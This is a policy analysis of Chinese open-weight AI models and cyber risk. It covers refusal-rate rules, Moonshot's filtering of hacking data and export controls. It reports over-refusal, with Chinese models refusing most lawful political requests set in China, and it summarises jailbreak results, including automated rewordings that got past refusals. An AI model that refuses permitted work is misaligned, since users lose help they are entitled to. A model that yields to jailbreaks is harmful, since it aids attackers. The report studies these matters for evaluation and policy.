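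A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, sets out tests for complying with the rules. It lists 31 risks, which do not include hacking. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences, seven are violations of people's rights, and two are kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answer. Three of the first eight concern the state directly (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism).

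Providers need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of them. They need another 500 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Most published safety tests don't limit both the compliance rate and the false refusal rate, as this document does. But the questions to refuse only have to cover the values and discrimination categories. For malware, the document gives a general instruction to watch for people using AI to write it, but sets no minimum number of questions or target rate.

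A company that has to pass this test will put effort into political refusals. It has no comparable reason to make its model refuse exploit development, especially when that would annoy legitimate programmers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both refuse most openly malicious cyber requests, so Chinese developers do train some refusals that the document doesn't require. The rules can help explain why developers haven't extended these refusals to dual-use work.

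American developers' cyber safeguards did not come from a content law either. But the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after reports of a jailbreak, so in at least that case, government pressure was about misuse rather than political speech.

### Refusals on Chinese politics

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* provides the best evidence that Chinese developers can build models that refuse often. The researchers tested Doubao (ByteDance's model), DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, along with four American models. They wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed.

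| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Refused, invented place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people. Among requests that supported the government, they refused 23.6% of those for expressing an opinion and 53.7% of those for mobilising others. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which allowed some criticism but suppressed material that could bring people together. The models were stricter than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

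When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of answering them, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The models therefore seem to have understood the distinction but misapplied it when answering, which led them to over-refuse.

The study cannot establish that Chinese law caused these results. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, and Chinese law is unlikely to be the reason. The study also counted blocks by a platform's content filter as refusals, so the 86.1% may overstate the refusal rate of the weights alone.

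A broader comparison was inconclusive. The researchers matched political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found that the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political ones. But about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups produced a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers excluded GPT-4o and Gemini. So there is strong evidence that these Chinese models are strict about Chinese politics, but only weak evidence that they are unusually strict about politics in general.

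The Chinese models were strict, but an automated search for other wordings got answers to 74.5% of the English requests they had at first refused. If Beijing added cyberattacks to the list of things models must refuse, they would probably refuse more plainly worded requests, including some from defenders, without adding much protection against a determined attacker.

Counting only outright refusals can also understate how much a model withholds. The models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, either by redirecting the user or by giving heavily qualified help. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. An evaluator who tests hacking requests only in English and counts only explicit refusals could likewise underestimate what a model withholds.

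### What developers disclose

What a developer publishes with a model indicates its priorities. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported coding results and called the model the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but anyone deciding whether to use the model had to wait for results from outside testers. By August the company was advertising GLM-5.3's cyber scores and listing its safeguards, although developers usually have more commercial incentive to publish a high CyberGym score than a compliance rate.

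DeepSeek disclosed more in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and better when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system. That system is separate from the model, so people who download R1 don't get it. In the month the paper appeared, CAISI reported that R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. The two results are compatible if the model is reasonably safe except when jailbroken.

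DeepSeek also paid for Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813, which found large drops in safety under adaptive attacks. Few developers anywhere commission outside assessments and let the assessors publish such unfavorable results.

DeepSeek's paper and a compliance rate for Z.ai's model would not show what happens after someone retrains the weights. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that even these versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. The researchers thought gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier.

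This is the right question to ask about an open-weight model, because an attacker can modify the model before using it. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a determined outside group might have found a better way to train the model. The study's reassuring conclusion applies to gpt-oss, a 2025 model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are far more capable and would need their own studies.

### Moonshot's data filtering

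Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most unusual step taken by any Chinese developer. Maier (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's explanation in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot increased post-training. The company traced this partly to security-related content in the general data used in mid-training, a stage between the initial training on large amounts of text and the final tuning. It also identified security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, as a source of the improvement.

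Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages and kept general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that data left in, using an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's defences switched on.

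Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds scores for the older Kimi K3 and for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Moonshot hasn't published the test. All four scores are exactly what a test of 21 tasks would produce, which makes it possible to estimate how much chance could have affected them:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 | 95% interval |
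| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 | 71% to 97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | 65% to 95% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 | 60% to 92% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 17% to 55% |

The count of 21 tasks is an inference, and a multiple such as 42 would also fit. If 21 is right, the 9.5-point reduction amounts to two tasks. If the two versions were equally good and their results differed on only two tasks, the unfiltered version would do better on both a quarter of the time by chance. Removing training data on hacking very probably reduces hacking skill somewhat, but this test is weak evidence of how much.

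The improvement over K3 is much too large to be chance. The filtered model kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered model's gain. Of Moonshot's two open-weight releases, the filtered model would therefore be far more useful to an attacker for writing exploits, even though its hacking ability was reduced.

These results do not show that K3.1 Pro can exploit 81% of flaws in general. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, while Moonshot reports that it did so on a third of the in-house tasks. The in-house test is presumably easier for these models, perhaps because of the hint or the choice of software.

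It is also unclear whether removing the data harmed ordinary programming ability, because the published accounts don't include a score for the unfiltered version. The released model is strong at programming. Kimi's announcement reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether the change lasts

The advantage of filtering training data over training a model to refuse is that no prompt can bring out an ability the model never acquired. Refusal training leaves the ability in the weights, which is why FAR.AI could get harmful answers from K3.1 Pro with a simple jailbreak.

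However, further training might supply it. The published accounts of Moonshot's test don't say whether the company tried this, a serious omission for a model that anyone can modify. OpenAI designed its gpt-oss study to answer this kind of question, and Moonshot could have adapted the method.

Removing dangerous material from training data has shown some promise in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological weapons and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The models resisted substantial later training intended to restore the knowledge. However, they could still use the information when a user supplied it, and an agent that can read documentation can get missing information in much the same way.

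Two things suggest that Moonshot's approach will be less effective. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. If so, the filtering came too late to affect whatever K3 had learned about security in its initial training. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming and debugging skills, which Moonshot deliberately kept, so anyone trying to restore the missing ability would start with a model that is already excellent at programming.

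TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face. Independent researchers can now measure how well the released model hacks, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison with the unfiltered version, which they still don't have.

### Moonshot's release principle

Moonshot says it tries not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually.

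It is good that Moonshot has stated a principle, because others can hold the company to it. But the principle depends on what other companies have already released. If closed models become twice as dangerous, it permits an open-weight model that is nearly twice as dangerous. It also treats a closed model protected by classifiers and account checks as equivalent to downloadable weights that have neither, even though an attacker may get much less help from the stronger closed model than from the weaker open one.

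On Moonshot's test, the filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from just above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's to just below it. That may have little effect on criminals, who can use DeepSeek instead. The FBI found that many of those running the ARTEX attack framework already do. A single developer can avoid adding to the risk, but limiting its model's capabilities makes much more difference if its rivals do the same.

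Moonshot also has commercial reasons to publish its weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model, but it also means Moonshot can't rely on its own filters to prevent misuse. Moonshot therefore has more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to change the model itself.

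### What defenders lose

According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Removing security data makes this harder, because a company auditing an old system may need an exploit to tell whether a flaw is serious enough to justify an expensive repair.

The loss of skill may extend beyond exploit development. Moonshot removed security-related data in general, which could include material that helps a model recognise malware, review code or interpret logs. Its test covered only exploit development, so nobody knows how K3.1 Pro's defensive skills changed. Repeating Semgrep's code review test on the filtered and unfiltered versions would be a simple way to find out.

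Defenders notice a refusal immediately and can try another model or apply for trusted access, but they may not notice when a model lacks knowledge. If K3.1 Pro reviews code and reports no problems, the code may be safe, or the model may have overlooked a flaw that the unfiltered version would have found. Approval from Moonshot wouldn't supply the missing knowledge unless the company offered vetted users a different model.

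For now, the harm to defenders is probably small, since the measured reduction is modest and they can also use DeepSeek or GLM. The harm would grow if every open-weight developer removed the same data more thoroughly. Large companies could still get access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, but independent testers, who already have trouble qualifying for access, would have few alternatives. A better approach might be to remove material on building reliable exploits but keep material on finding and fixing flaws. It isn't clear how far the two can be separated, because software developers learn what to fix partly by understanding how an attack works.

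### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, a week before Moonshot's announcement, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026).

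The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery by requiring a licence. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) said that attackers could use technologies like those for malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. Other proposed bans are more about protecting China's secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve the military or central government.

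The controls would treat open-weight developers leniently. The ministry would license open-source releases of AI technology automatically, approving them almost as soon as a company files. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Xinhua also reports that the controls would not cover access to restricted models through programming interfaces, apps or websites, nor lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on a customer's systems abroad would count as an export.

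The argument for the draft is that it applies before release, the last point at which anyone can control a model's weights. It could stop a company from selling a specialised malware generator abroad while still allowing exports of ordinary models. Even if licences were granted automatically, officials would have a record of the models about to leave the country.

The main objection is that dangerous ability is rarely a separate technology. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's hacking skill grew out of broad training, so a company can publish a model that is good at writing exploits while honestly describing it as a coding model. The malware ban will miss such models if officials read it narrowly, but a broad reading could cover most capable coding models and conflict with the government's stated support for open source.

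The draft's exemption for hosted access is another weakness. The attacker Unit 42 described used DeepSeek through its API, which the draft would not restrict. The draft could also make it harder for foreign defenders to buy Chinese tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

Public comment closed on 15 November. The notice also introduced a registration requirement that took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list comes into force. Companies transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad must declare the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights during this period, so the proposal evidently didn't stop the release. The proposal probably wasn't the original reason for the filtering either, because Moonshot must have begun training the model before the draft appeared. Companies may have known about the draft in advance,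 however.

### The American debate

In the United States, policymakers and others debate both whether American companies should publish the weights of powerful models and whether Americans should use Chinese open-weight models. Restricting either publication or use would have little effect on the other.

The argument against publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone, and that delay gives defenders time to fix flaws before an equally capable model is available to everyone.

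Some critics object to open weights on broader grounds. Scientific American cites Dean W. Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI. He warned that if open-weight models became dominant, the result could be "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI earns its money from closed models, although it has also published the open-weight gpt-oss.

An American ban on open-weight models would not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Criminals would still have the strongest open-weight models, while American defenders would lose domestic alternatives such as Ergo. This argument against a ban is less convincing for a model well ahead of every Chinese one. If Anthropic published Mythos's weights, it would give attackers something they can't already download, so a restriction limited to models more capable than any existing open-weight model would be easier to justify.

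US federal policy has so far favoured open-weight models. In 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. Both documents came out before such models could carry out a full simulated network attack, so the evidence behind the 2024 advice is out of date.

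Other proposals target Chinese models, such as a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Supporters of such measures can point out that outsiders cannot fully check what a model was trained on, and that depending on a rival country's technology is risky in a crisis. But criminals would ignore an import ban, while companies in Hugging Face's position would have to do their forensic work with a weaker model or one that refuses to help.

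The White House has put pressure on the developers. In July 2026 it accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. Limiting access to chips can slow the training of the next model and make large models more expensive to serve, but it has no effect on weights already downloaded. The US government could also press Hugging Face, an American company, to take Chinese models down, but people would then get them from Chinese hosts or from one another.
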